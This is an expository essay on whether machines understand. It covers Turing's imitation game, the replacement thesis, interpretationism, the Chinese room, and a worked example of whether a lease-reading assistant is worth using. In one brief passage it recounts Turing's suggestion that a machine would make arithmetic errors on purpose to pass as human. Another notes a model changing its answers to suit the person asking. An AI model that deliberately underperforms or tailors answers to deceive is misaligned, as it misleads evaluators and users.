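# Functional criteria for machine understanding

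## What is being asked when we ask whether a machine understands?

Machine understanding concerns whether an artificial system can understand something, such as a language, a subject or a person, and what it would take to show that it does. Disagreements about it are partly about the facts of particular systems and partly about the meaning of "understand". A functional criterion is one way to deal with the disagreement over meaning. Whoever applies it checks whether a system does what an understander would do, well enough for a stated purpose, and leaves aside whether the system "really" understands. The replacement thesis, a stronger claim behind the criterion, holds that questions about practical competence can replace the question about real understanding. Its best-known ancestor is in Alan Turing's work of 1950. Judging the thesis requires knowing what the question about real understanding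 means.

Docusign, a company that sells electronic signatures, has an AI assistant that summarises contracts and answers signers' questions, such as what happens if the contract is cancelled or when a warranty ends. The company advertises that signers will "truly understand" what they are signing. It is natural to ask whether the assistant understands the contract too.

Assistants of this kind typically run on a language model, a neural network that developers have trained to continue text. A neural network is a very large collection of adjustable numbers that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word or word fragment. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the text that actually followed more probable. Developers usually train the model further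 on examples and ratings of good answers so that it follows instructions. The law professors Arbel and Hoffman (2026) write in *Generative Gap Filling* that prediction over billions of sentences yields patterns "from surface syntax to deeper level representations of meaning". Few people would contest that models learn syntax, and much of the dispute about machine understanding is over whether they also represent meaning.

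### Which system, which target

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, treats understanding as a relation between a system and a target. The question of whether the contract assistant understands is incomplete until we specify the system, the target and the sense of "understand".

The system might be the language model alone, the model together with the software that retrieves the relevant clauses for it, or both of these plus a lawyer who checks the answers. Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels of this sort. The choice of system can change whether we judge that it understands. In *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence*, Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik (2024) describe a driver, Bob, who is bad at explaining or recognising safe driving but has an excellent record in a car whose safety system prompts him.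 The safety system cannot drive without Bob. Bob does not understand safe driving in the way that someone who drives safely unaided does, but he and the safety system together drive well.

The name of a test often suggests a broader target of understanding than the test covers. *CUAD* (Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset; Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) is a collection of contracts with more than 13,000 expert annotations, and its task is to highlight the passages that a human should review. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on the same material. A model receives a whole contract and a question, such as when the contract takes effect, and must return the sentences that answer it or report that no clause does. A system could do this perfectly and still be unable to determine whether a clause is enforceable or what breaking it would cost the signer.

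Arbel and Hoffman ran an experiment that separates two further targets, understanding contracts in general and understanding a particular contract. They took three real contracts, hid a clause that the parties had negotiated, described a dispute that the clause would settle, and asked people and language models to pick the outcome from four options. The models were right 88% of the time and lawyers 59%. When the experimenters gave the models only the contract's title and the questions, accuracy fell to 68%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing. Removing the text did not lower accuracy on two of the contracts, but on the third, an agreement between a talent agency and a touring rapper, accuracy dropped almost to chance. From this small sample, Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from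 the particular wording. A person about to sign a contract cares mostly about whether the model understands that contract.

### What the word could mean

Understanding something also requires more than knowing it. Zhang and colleagues point out that "Bob knows his phone number" is an ordinary sentence, but "Bob understands his phone number" sounds odd unless Bob can do something extra with the number, such as dial it from abroad. Which extra abilities matter depends on what is being understood, and philosophers have not agreed on a general rule. Chen and colleagues sort the options into two core accounts and two requirements that can be added to either.

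On a model-based account, whether a system understands something depends on whether it contains a suitable internal model of it. "Model" here means an internal representation whose structure matches that of its target, as a map matches a town. A language model may contain such a representation, but the term does not refer to the language model itself. For a contract, the internal model might be a record of who owes what to whom and on what conditions. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) defends an account of this type, on which a system understands a property of its target when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, stable principles connect that model to the target, and the model and principles together support reliable prediction. Freeborn thinks current systems often meet this standard, though they generally fall short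 of the ideal of scientific understanding.

An ability-based account treats understanding as the ability to make predictions, solve problems, and say how things would have gone if some detail had been different. The contract assistant would understand a cancellation clause if it could work out what follows when notice arrives a day late, or when the other side has already broken the agreement. Its internal workings would matter only as a cause of these successes.

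The first added requirement concerns causal history, or etiology. Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality; beliefs, sentences and road signs have it. Suppose an image classifier sorts a picture into "class 949". Chen and colleagues note that, on the causal-history view, this label is about strawberries because the training pictures were of strawberries and the people who labelled them had strawberries in mind. The link between a symbol and the thing it stands for is its grounding. Some philosophers hold that a language model's words are grounded through the people who wrote its training text. Others reply that grounding takes senses and a body, or an intention to communicate. A related worry is that intentionality can be borrowed. A printed warranty is about a particular boiler only because people read it that way, so philosophers call its intentionality derived.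 They call the intentionality of the owner's belief about the boiler original, because the belief seems to need no reader.

The other added requirement is experience, or phenomenology. A mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is means that the girl has not felt it, even if she uses the word correctly. Requiring experience is somewhat plausible for understanding love or grief, but much less so for understanding a notice period.

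### Two predictors of a falling object

To see how much hangs on the choice of account, Chen and colleagues imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. The first, LOOK-UP, is a lookup table, a stored list that pairs each input with an output and computes nothing further. Its entries are observations: how far an object fell in one second, in two seconds and so on. The second, EQUATION, computes

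d = ½gt²

where d is the distance, t the time since release and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. For two seconds it returns 19.6 metres. The formula leaves out air resistance, so where LOOK-UP has a real measurement on file, LOOK-UP can be the more accurate of the two. On the same imagined test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the items right and EQUATION 76%.

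On a model-based account, EQUATION understands more, whatever the scores. It explicitly represents how distance depends on time (doubling the time quadruples the distance). LOOK-UP's numbers may roughly fit that pattern, but nothing in its list represents the pattern itself. One difficulty for this account is that an inner representation might have no effect on what a system does. People hesitate to say that someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if he keeps misapplying it, even if a scan were to find the law encoded in his brain.

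An ability-based account could favour either system, depending on which ability it counts. If the ability is scoring well on that test, the account favours LOOK-UP, which scored seven points higher. But most people who judge systems by performance also want generalisation, which is success on cases unlike those a system was trained on. Given 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP returns nothing if its list holds only whole seconds. An ability account that counts generalisation therefore also favours EQUATION, so people who judge by behaviour need not favour LOOK-UP.

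Causal history doesn't give a straightforward ranking of LOOK-UP and EQUATION. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, they connect it directly to actual falls, air resistance included, and it might therefore understand a narrow target: falls of that sort in those conditions. It would be too generous to say it also understands gravity. EQUATION's history isn't stated, but Chen and colleagues think its formula is good evidence that real measurements shaped it at some point, in which case they accept that it might understand something broader. The two systems therefore differ in what they understand as much as in how much they understand.

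Requiring experience does not help to distinguish the two systems, since nothing in the description suggests that either feels anything. The appeal of this requirement is clearer in John Searle's Chinese room, where a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by using a rule book. He presumably lacks the experience a Chinese speaker has of following the conversation.

### Constitution and evidence

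Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists considering these results. Dr Benchmark thinks that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding, and Dr Decode thinks that EQUATION does. They agree on every fact about both systems, so more testing will not settle their disagreement. Dr Benchmark holds that good performance at least partly constitutes understanding, while Dr Decode treats the score as fallible evidence of something inside the system.

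A driving test illustrates the difference. Passing is evidence that a person can drive, but being able to drive consists in handling a car in ordinary traffic, not in passing the test. The example also shows that someone who holds an ability-based account needs the distinction as much as Dr Decode does. On such an account, understanding consists in competence, which is what the system can do across a whole range of cases. A test samples performance, which is what the system does on a given occasion, so an inference from the sample to competence can be wrong.

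A total score can hide changes in a model's answers. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) describes a small language model that judged whether contracts supported certain statements, under two test conditions that left the contracts and statements unchanged. The model got 68 of 90 right under each condition, but nine of its answers differed. Four went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, so the ninth must have gone from one wrong answer to another.

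The inference also depends on assumptions about who takes the test. Law graduates who pass the bar exam have normally acquired a good deal that the exam does not directly measure, and licensing bodies can rely on that. Chen and colleagues warn that the same score from a language model may not imply the same things, because the model has no experience of practice and may not generalise as a graduate does.

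Tests of generalisation also need care, because new cases can resemble old ones. Arbel and Hoffman repeated their experiment with one hidden clause in each of 119 recent commercial contracts, and six models picked the right option 87% of the time. Two of the models had a published training cutoff of August 2025, and 112 of the contracts became public after that date, so those two models could not have memorised them. But most contracts follow the conventions of their type. The models were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause matched the usual default, but only 59.8% of the time when it went against the default. A language model classified the clauses as usual or unusual, and Arbel and Hoffman call the result suggestive. A model that only recited standard terms would have scored close to zero on the unusual clauses, so these models evidently did more than that, though a reader who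 saw only the 87% would overestimate their accuracy on unusual contracts.

### Three senses of "functional"

Writers on machine understanding use "functional" in three ways, and slide between them easily.

"Understanding" can refer to outward ability, meaning what a system does with its inputs. Zhang and colleagues define this formally. Let O be an object and V a verifier, whoever is judging the subject's understanding of O. Let S be the set of all pairs (I, I_out), where I is a list of inputs that V considers relevant to O and I_out is what the subject produces from them. They propose that S fully characterises the subject's understanding of O in V's view, so two systems with the same S have the same understanding even if they work differently inside. The definition sets no threshold for what counts as understanding, and the verdict depends on the verifier's competence. For example, someone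 who cannot tell French from English might credit a model with understanding English after watching it handle French.

"Functional" can also refer to the role of an inner state. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind identify a mental state by its causes and effects. Pain, on this view, is roughly the state that injury causes and that leads to wincing and avoidance, whatever the creature is made of. Similarly, a pattern of activity inside the contract assistant would play the role of a record of the notice period if the notice clause produced it and it guided the answers about cancellation. Systems that give all the same outward responses could still differ in the roles of their inner states, as LOOK-UP and EQUATION do on the times for which they return the same distance.

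In everyday use, "functional" also describes a thing that does its job. Whether it does depends on what somebody wants from it, so a knife too blunt for bread may still open letters well. Chen and colleagues allow that performance may matter most where AI systems are tools. They think other accounts may suit other purposes better, such as a model-based account for researchers who study a chess program to learn how it wins.

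From here on, a functional criterion combines outward ability with fitness for a purpose. The ability determines what to test, and the purpose determines the range of cases and the pass mark. Inner roles, called "functional roles" here, matter when a system's outward performance leaves it unclear what the system would do in untested cases or which part of it produces the performance.

For the contract assistant, the question is then roughly whether the language model and its clause search together answer a tenant's questions about ending this lease, including questions about its odd terms, reliably enough for her to act without a lawyer. A trial could test this. If accuracy on the odd terms were close to the 60% that models achieved on hidden terms, the assistant would fail. The same assistant might easily pass for a lawyer who only wants to know which pages to read first.

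## Can the question be replaced by one about usefulness?

The tenant could learn from a trial of the contract assistant whether to rely on it, without anyone having to decide whether it really understands her lease. The replacement thesis generalises from cases like hers. Its defenders have meant different things by it since 1950, and some versions are much harder to defend than others.

### Turing's substitution

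Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" and drops it within a paragraph. Answering it would require defining "machine" and "think". If the definitions followed ordinary use, the answer would have to come from something like an opinion poll, which Turing thinks absurd. He substitutes a question about a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions from an interrogator, who tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before.

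Typing keeps looks and voice out of the game, and the questions can cover almost any subject. Turing saw that the game is unfair to machines, because a machine might do something that should be called thinking but lose because it differs so much from what people do. He called this objection very strong, but answered that nobody need worry about it if a machine could play well anyway. He therefore treats playing well as enough, without concluding that a machine that plays badly can't think.

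Turing discusses understanding in his reply to Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor who had said that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it has felt. Turing points out that oral examiners already use his game, with one player left out, to find out whether someone really understands a thing or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagines an examiner asking a sonnet-writer whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The sonnet-writer answers that it wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would scan but nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the sonnet-writer replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubts that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep this up. A critic who still demanded to feel the machine's thoughts would have the same difficulty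 with other people, for whom we usually accept "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

Turing's test measures whether a machine can pass for human, not whether it is useful. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the witness pauses for about thirty seconds before answering 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Later in the paper, Turing says that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would give it away. Such mistakes would help it in the game but make it bad at bookkeeping. The replacement thesis takes its form from Turing, who replaced a vague question about an inner property with a testable one about performance. Later writers changed the performance from passing for human to doing a job.

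Turing also forecast that in about fifty years a computer with roughly a billion binary digits of storage would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. His second forecast was that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, finds that half of this second forecast has come true. Members of the public now question language models every day and treat the replies as they would an expert's, but educated opinion remains divided. Rapaport distinguishes credulous judges, who are satisfied by a friendly conversation with a model, from incredulous ones, who know what to look for and probe for what is missing. He thinks current models satisfy only the credulous.

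Even if everybody came to talk as Turing predicted, we would learn little about machines. People may change how they talk because the machines have improved, or because they no longer check what the machines can do. In 1950 Turing ruled out an opinion poll as a way of answering the question, and a later poll with a different result would be no better.

### What happens to the old question

Turing believed the question he replaced was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he also said that we cannot altogether abandon it, since people will disagree about whether the substitution is appropriate. These remarks are hard to reconcile, and the same ambiguity remains in the replacement thesis, which has three versions of differing strength.

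Dismissal is the claim that the old question is empty, because once everyone agrees about what a system can do and how it works, there is nothing left to be right or wrong about. Identification is the claim that competence settles the old question, because understanding is nothing beyond competence. Setting aside is the more modest claim that one can answer the practical question and leave the old one open.

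Dismissal and identification are easy to confuse because people who hold either view refuse to look for anything beyond competence. They respond differently when asked whether a flawless contract assistant understands contracts. Those who identify understanding with competence say yes, while those who dismiss the question decline to answer. Someone who has set the question aside can say "perhaps not" and still recommend the assistant.

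Turing dismisses the question as meaningless, but in practice he often comes closer to setting it aside. For example, he grants that there is some mystery about consciousness, and denies only that anyone has to solve it before finding out how machines would do in the imitation game.

### Is the dispute only about a word?

Aaron Sloman dismissed the question most clearly in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985). He argues that "understanding" names a cluster of capabilities, and that people, animals and machines have different subsets of it. A system that uses symbols, for example, might build complex symbols from simple ones by rules, associate symbols with objects, check whether a statement is true, infer new statements from old ones, correct errors in what it has stored, extend its own language, or use symbols to set itself goals. Sloman thinks the everyday word "understanding"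 has never been precise enough to settle which of these are necessary for "REAL" understanding.

Even ordinary computers have some of the capabilities on the list. The symbol for a memory location makes the machine act on that location, however people interpret the symbol. Sloman counts this as a primitive kind of meaning that the machine itself attaches to the symbol, and notes that nothing comparable happens in a filing cabinet. Other capabilities are harder to achieve. What people understand matters to them, and for information to matter to a machine, the machine would need desires and preferences of its own. Sloman argues that a machine without these could understand well enough to be a "slavish servant", but that nobody should trust it to run a large company or look after children. This replaces the general question of whether a machine really understands with the question of which capabilities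 a particular job requires.

Sloman admits that even after a complete account of how a machine resembles a human being and how it differs, people will still want to ask whether it can really feel pain, and they will point inwardly at their own pain to show what they mean. He compares this to pointing at a spot in empty space and asking whether one's finger will be in *this* location in five minutes. Before Einstein, that question seemed to have a definite answer. Sloman thinks it rests on a mistake, because there is only a network of relationships and no enduring "this place" to return to. He says the remaining question about machines is ultimately an ethical one, which calls for a decision about how to treat them.

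Dismissing the question looks right when the parties agree on every relevant fact, as the imaginary Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode did about LOOK-UP and EQUATION. If one of them prefers to keep the word "understands" for systems with an explicit formula inside, it is hard to see what discovery could prove him wrong. Dismissal is less convincing for the leftover, because whether we should avoid hurting a machine seems to depend on whether anything can hurt it, and deciding to treat it kindly wouldn't make that true. Sloman would need to show that pain resembles location in the relevant way, which someone in pain may reasonably doubt.

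### Is understanding anything beyond competence?

Much of the support for identification comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from what its makers designed it to do, or by treating it as a rational agent that does whatever makes sense given its beliefs and desires. In 1971 Dennett named this last approach the intentional stance. *Large Language Models* (van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a person running towards a bus stop. Anyone who credits the runner with a desire to catch the bus can predict that she may wave to the driver, without knowing anything about her nerves and muscles. The stance works on the contract assistant too. If the assistant "thinks" the notice period is 60 days, it will presumably say that notice given on 1 March runs out on 30 April.

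So far this is a method of prediction. Interpretationism goes further and identifies having beliefs with being predictable in this way. An obvious worry is that too many things would then have beliefs, since we could say that a thermometer believes the room is cold. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), interpretationists such as Dennett answer that the attribution counts only if it explains the system better than we could by treating it as a physical system or an artifact. A thermometer fails this condition because talk of belief adds nothing to what we know about it from its construction. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that, on the viable theories of this kind, language agents (systems that use a language model to choose their actions) have beliefs and desires.

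How well the stance predicts language models is partly an empirical question. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes it as often helpful in practice, but sometimes significantly harder to apply to language models than to people or animals. Changing the context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Suppose the contract assistant tells the tenant that she must give 60 days' notice, but tells someone who writes like the landlord's lawyer that she must give 90. No single belief about the notice period predicts both answers. For an interpretationist, the worse an attribution predicts the model's behavior, the less of a belief there is to attribute.

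*AI and World Models* (2026) rejects this approach for language models. It argues that people instinctively read beliefs and feelings into anything that converses with them, and that this instinct is dangerous because a language model has neither inside it. An interpretationist would reply that looking inside the model is the wrong way to decide whether it has beliefs. The warning holds either way, since one can think that belief is a matter of how best to predict a system and still think that the public is far too quick to attribute beliefs. Dennett shared this concern and, as Rapaport notes, urged people not to trust "counterfeit people".

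Other philosophers tie understanding to competence without going through belief. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) singles out Robert Brandom and Philipp Koralus. Brandom holds that a student who wants to understand mathematics should practise the moves until he has mastered them, rather than wait for an "inner light" to go on, and that this mastery is the understanding. Koralus says that competence is what is worth caring about in the notion of understanding. The paper groups the two together, but Koralus's remark is weaker, because it allows that there may be more to understanding and implies only that the rest isn't worth caring about. The input-output definition by Zhang and colleagues is closer to Brandom's view.

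Against both, Queloz and Beckmann argue that competence and understanding are different kinds of property. Competence shows in what someone succeeds in doing, while understanding concerns how her mind is organised, especially whether she has a mental model of how the parts of a subject are related. A novice driver may know to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red. A mechanic knows that the radiator cools the fluid that cools the engine, and that a faulty thermostat can stop the fluid from circulating, so he can work out what to repair. Competence does not always come from such a model, as with Achilles, who was formidable in battle mostly because of his strength, speed and reflexes.

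They hypothesize that we have a concept of understanding because it serves as a proxy for robust competence, the ability to keep succeeding when circumstances change. We constantly need to know whom to trust and whom to learn from. Track records take work to collect and mostly cover routine conditions. It is quicker to ask a mechanic what caused the fault, or what would happen if the thermostat were stuck open.

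This seems a good objection to identification, since a proxy is of no use if it is the same thing as what it stands in for. It is a much weaker objection to the replacement thesis as a whole. If we ask about understanding to find out about robust competence, then anyone who could measure that competence directly would not need to ask about understanding when deciding whom to trust.

Searle's Chinese room and Ned Block's imagined machine that finds every reply in a stored list are also objections to identifying understanding with competence. If either objection works, a system could be fully competent without understanding anything. Neither is an objection to setting aside the question of whether a system understands and asking only whether it is useful.

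### Leaving the question open

van Dijk and colleagues give one reason for doing that, which is that nobody can answer the question. "Real" understanding would consist of mental states, and we cannot observe those from the outside in anyone, whether human or machine. We attribute them to one another because doing so simplifies a very complicated organism and lets us predict it. Whether to attribute them to a language model therefore depends, they conclude, on the practical value of the attribution, and not on whether the model actually has such states.

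The value of describing a system in mental terms varies with the purpose. A user may find it efficient to explain an error by saying that the system "confuses" one thing with another, or to ask how strongly it believes an answer. Physical models work better for landing a rover on Mars. Scientists who study language models may reasonably refuse to talk this way, because they also want a theory that is simple, broad and consistent with accounts of mental states in other fields. Van Dijk and colleagues add that they are explaining why people attribute minds to language models and when it could be justified, not telling anyone to do it.

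However, their argument is about whether a way of talking is useful, while the replacement thesis is about whether systems are. It could be extremely useful to say that an assistant "confuses the deposit with the first month's rent", even if nobody should use that assistant. So a reader who accepts their whole account would still need a further reason to think that only practical competence matters when choosing a system. Their claim that the disputed states are inaccessible in principle is also stronger than it needs to be. On a model-based account of understanding, part of the dispute is whether a system contains a certain kind of representation, and researchers can look for one inside a neural network. Van Dijk and colleagues do not object to such research, which they regard as explanation at a different level.

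Among current defenders, Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, comes closest to the thesis as it applies to everyday decisions. Lin wants people to stop asking whether a system has a mind and to ask instead which tasks it can reliably perform and what kinds of agency they are tacitly attributing to it. He separates functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and experiential understanding that people have. In his view, current models show a good deal of functional understanding in limited domains but lack the human kind. He therefore answers the old question in the negative before turning to the practical one. This is consistent with setting the old question aside, which requires only that people should be able to answer the practical question without settling the old one first.

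Rapaport thinks that whether language models "really" are intelligent, a term he uses broadly enough to include understanding, is irrelevant to learning how to deal with them. He does list eighteen requirements for human intelligence, including a concern for truth, and argues that current models lack many of them. But the question he puts first is whether *we take* a system to be intelligent, and one of his own examples shows why that cannot guide decisions about use. When he searched for the actor David Alan Grier, Google's AI-generated summary described an actor and comedian who was also a professor of science and technology policy. Rapaport was impressed until he checked and found that there are two men of that name. His being impressed was no help in deciding whether to rely on the summary. Rapaport draws much the same lesson and advises readers to err on the side of incredulity.

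### The argument, and where it can fail

Behind the various texts there is a short argument:

1. Practical decisions about a system depend on what the system will do in use.
2. We can test what it will do in use without settling whether it really understands.
3. So, for those decisions, the practical question suffices.

This argument supports only setting the old question aside. Its premises don't suggest that the question is empty or that understanding is the same as competence, so anyone who wants those conclusions has to argue for them separately. Either one would make the argument's conclusion easy to reach, though. No decision can depend on an empty question, and if understanding is competence, testing the competence also answers the old question.

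The objection to premise 1 is that some practical decisions depend on more than what a system will do. A lonely person may want to be understood, not merely to receive the replies an understanding friend would give. Sloman's ethical question of how to treat machines is also clearly practical, and listing what they will do for us doesn't settle it. The premise is plausible for decisions about whether to use a system as a tool, such as the tenant's decision about the assistant, and the conclusion should be limited to those.

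One objection to premise 2 is that tests are finite. Sloman imagines a programmer who anticipates all the testers' questions and stores an answer to each in a huge lookup table. The machine passes but later produces "nasty surprises", because no finite set of tests can establish what it would do in untested cases. He says it would be unwise to rely on such a machine just because it has worked so far. He concludes that we have to adopt what Dennett calls the design stance and ask how the machine produces its behaviour. Queloz and Beckmann make a similar point about people. Two students can get identical exam results, one by rote learning and the other by grasping the principle, but only the second is likely to cope with a new kind of problem.

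A defender of the thesis can accept nearly all of this. The aim is still to know what the system will do, and facts about its construction are evidence about that, just as engineers inspect the steel in a bridge to find out whether it will hold. But the defender has to give up the idea that a record of past outputs is always enough. The premise then becomes that we can use tests and whatever we know about how a system works to find out what it will do, well enough for the stakes.

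The repaired premise has a different problem. Suppose we inspect the assistant and find a well-organised internal model of how leases work, which is why we expect it to handle unfamiliar clauses. On a model-based account, we have then discovered that it understands leases. The practical inquiry has settled the old question too, so, contrary to premise 2, we cannot keep the two apart. A defender might doubt that this is much of a defeat, since the conclusion survives and whoever pursued the practical question still got everything the decision required. But the old question would have been answered rather than replaced. It would stay open only for people who think that understanding requires something more, such as experience or the right causal history.

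The thesis may also fit machines better than people. The quick probes that Queloz and Beckmann recommend work because, in people, the ability to explain a thing usually goes with the ability to handle it. Rapaport recounts how the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns for a mathematician in a translation. It replied, sensibly, that her first name, Vera, is a woman's name. Rapaport asked Fortnow how he knew that this was the real explanation and not just more likely-sounding text. Fortnow conceded that one could hope at best for an oversimplified view of the model's reasoning. People make up reasons too, as Rapaport points out, but we have long experience of how far a person's good explanation predicts good work. We lack that experience with a new model, which is a reason to measure the work itself.

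### How useful is useful enough?

Imagine a lettings agency that wants the contract assistant to read each lease and report the last day on which the tenant can give notice. Let *p* be the assistant's accuracy, the share of leases for which it reports the right date. A right date brings a benefit *B* in staff time saved, and a wrong date that nobody catches costs *C*. The agency can pay a clerk to check each date, at a cost of *k* per lease, and the clerk catches a share *d* of the errors. When she catches one, she works out the date by hand as she would have done without the assistant, so the agency gains nothing on that lease and is out of pocket only for the check. The average value of the assistant per lease is then

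value = *pB* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*C* − *k*

The middle term is the share of leases that the assistant gets wrong, times the share of those errors that slip past the clerk, times what each one costs. Take *B* to be £10 and *C* to be £500, and compare three arrangements:

| Arrangement | *p* | *d* | *k* | Value per lease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A, no checking | 0.95 | 0 | £0 | −£15.50 |
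| Assistant A, with a clerk | 0.95 | 0.90 | £2 | +£5.00 |
| Assistant B, with a clerk | 0.90 | 0.99 | £2 | +£6.50 |

Unchecked, assistant A earns an average of £9.50 per lease and loses £25 to errors. It is 95% accurate, but at these prices an unchecked assistant has to be right slightly more than 98% of the time to break even. With the clerk checking, the expected loss from errors falls to £2.50, and A becomes worth having. The clerk costs £2 a lease, so A is profitable as long as she catches more than 70% of its errors. Assistant B is wrong twice as often as A but is still the better buy, perhaps because it prints the relevant clause beside each date, so that the clerk can easily see when they don't match.

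The language model is the same in the first two rows, but it goes from a liability to an asset. Adding a clerk arguably changes the system, but usefulness can change even when no part of the system does. If landlords began to accept late notice for a small fee, so that an uncaught error cost £50 instead of £500, assistant A would be worth £7 per lease without any checking. Nobody would say that the lower cost had improved its understanding of leases.

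So understanding cannot consist in usefulness. Someone who holds the identification view should say that understanding consists in competence, and that usefulness depends on competence, the arrangements around the system and the consequences of mistakes. A functional criterion still needs the calculation, which uses the system's purpose to set the pass mark.

Lin describes a real case of the same kind. In a randomised trial from 2024, doctors who had access to the language model GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could easily have been chance. GPT-4 on its own beat the doctors with conventional resources by 16 points. A follow-up trial used the same case descriptions and scoring scheme, but had doctor and model each assess the case independently before the model wrote a synthesis of the two assessments.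 Doctors working this way scored 82–85%, against 75% for those with conventional resources. Lin points out that only the workflow had changed, not the model. The trials measured scores on written cases and did not account for the consequences of errors, so they show a change in what doctors and model achieve together, but only suggest a change in value to a hospital.

The lettings agency should be careful with its own figures too. A clerk who has seen several hundred correct dates may stop looking closely and become a credulous judge in Rapaport's sense. If the share of errors she catches falls from 90% to 60%, assistant A loses £2.50 per lease. A's accuracy also depends on the leases it receives. If it scored only about 60% on unusual clauses, as Arbel and Hoffman's models did, it would lose about £16 on each unusual lease even with an alert clerk. An agency that had tested A only on standard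 leases would not expect this loss.

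## Can a system act like an understander and understand nothing?

Two thought experiments, published in 1980 and 1981, describe systems that are supposed to have the full competence of an understander but understand nothing. If either is right, the identification version of the replacement thesis is false.

### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to claims about story-reading programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues wrote at Yale. In one example story, a customer's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying. If someone asks whether he ate it, the program answers that he didn't, although that isn't stated in the story. It can do this because it contains a representation of what people generally know about restaurants.

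Searle imagines doing the program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing, which he can't read. He receives a second batch, then a third, along with rules in English that tell him which symbols to hand back. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call the three batches the script, the story and the questions, and they call what he returns the answers, but he doesn't know this. With good enough rules, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also gets stories and questions in English, and answers those too. From outside, his answers in the two languages are equally good, though he understands only the English.

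The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A computer program specifies operations on symbols by their form alone, whatever the symbols mean.
2. A person could carry out any program for answering questions in Chinese and still understand no Chinese.
3. A computer has nothing, just by running the program, that this person lacks.
4. So running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

The first premise is close to a definition of a program, and the second rests on the story of the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes a 1999 restatement that makes the third premise explicit. Most of the replies are really aimed at this third premise. Searle also puts the argument more briefly, saying that programs have syntax (rules for handling symbols) but no semantics (what the symbols mean).

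Searle's conclusion is narrower than people often suppose. He accepts that machines can think, since human beings are machines of a kind, and he leaves open whether something without neurons could think too. But he holds that anything that thinks must have causal powers equal to the brain's, and that following a program could not supply them.

This is an argument against identifying understanding with outward ability. It also applies to functionalists who identify understanding with the roles of inner states, if a program is enough to set up those roles.

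### Who is supposed to understand?

According to the systems reply, the man is only part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

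Defenders of the reply may say that his head now contains two systems, one for each language. Searle says the two are nothing alike, because the English one includes the knowledge that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the other has only a rule that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He adds that the only reason to credit the second system with understanding is that it passes Turing's test, and the dispute is about whether passing is enough.

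Searle is right that the systems reply doesn't show that anything understands Chinese. But his answer assumes that a system inside a man can't understand what the man doesn't, and that isn't obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the room with the "paper machine" for playing chess that Turing described in 1948, a set of written instructions that a person carries out by hand without needing to know that the symbols he writes are chess moves. Suppose he memorises the instructions and beats a good player. He would sincerely deny that he can play chess, yet it would be strange to say that his opponent had lost to nobody. So an ability can be present in someone who denies having it. For chess, the ability may be all we care about. Whether the same is true of understanding is the original disagreement, so I don't think either side wins this exchange.

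Searle also objects that the systems reply would attribute understanding to too many things, including stomachs, since we can describe digestion as information processing. This objection should trouble someone who thinks running the right program is enough for understanding more than someone who applies a functional criterion, because a stomach can't answer a question about a hamburger unless the person interpreting its output makes up the answer.

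### Giving the room a body

It is odd to say that the man in Searle's Chinese room has Chinese as good as his English, because he can do far more with English than write answers in it. If someone passes him a note in Chinese saying that the building is on fire, he will send back a suitably alarmed reply but stay where he is. Searle rejects the suggestion that "understanding" is too vague to argue over. He says that he understands English well, French less well, German even less well and Chinese not at all, and that clear cases like these are all he needs. Someone who dismisses the question as empty can reply that the clear cases differ in capability, as the fire example shows, and need not differ in anything else.

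The robot reply tries to supply the missing capabilities by putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that it can respond to a message about a fire by running. Searle first notes that anyone who makes this reply has accepted that understanding takes more than handling symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he hands back move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

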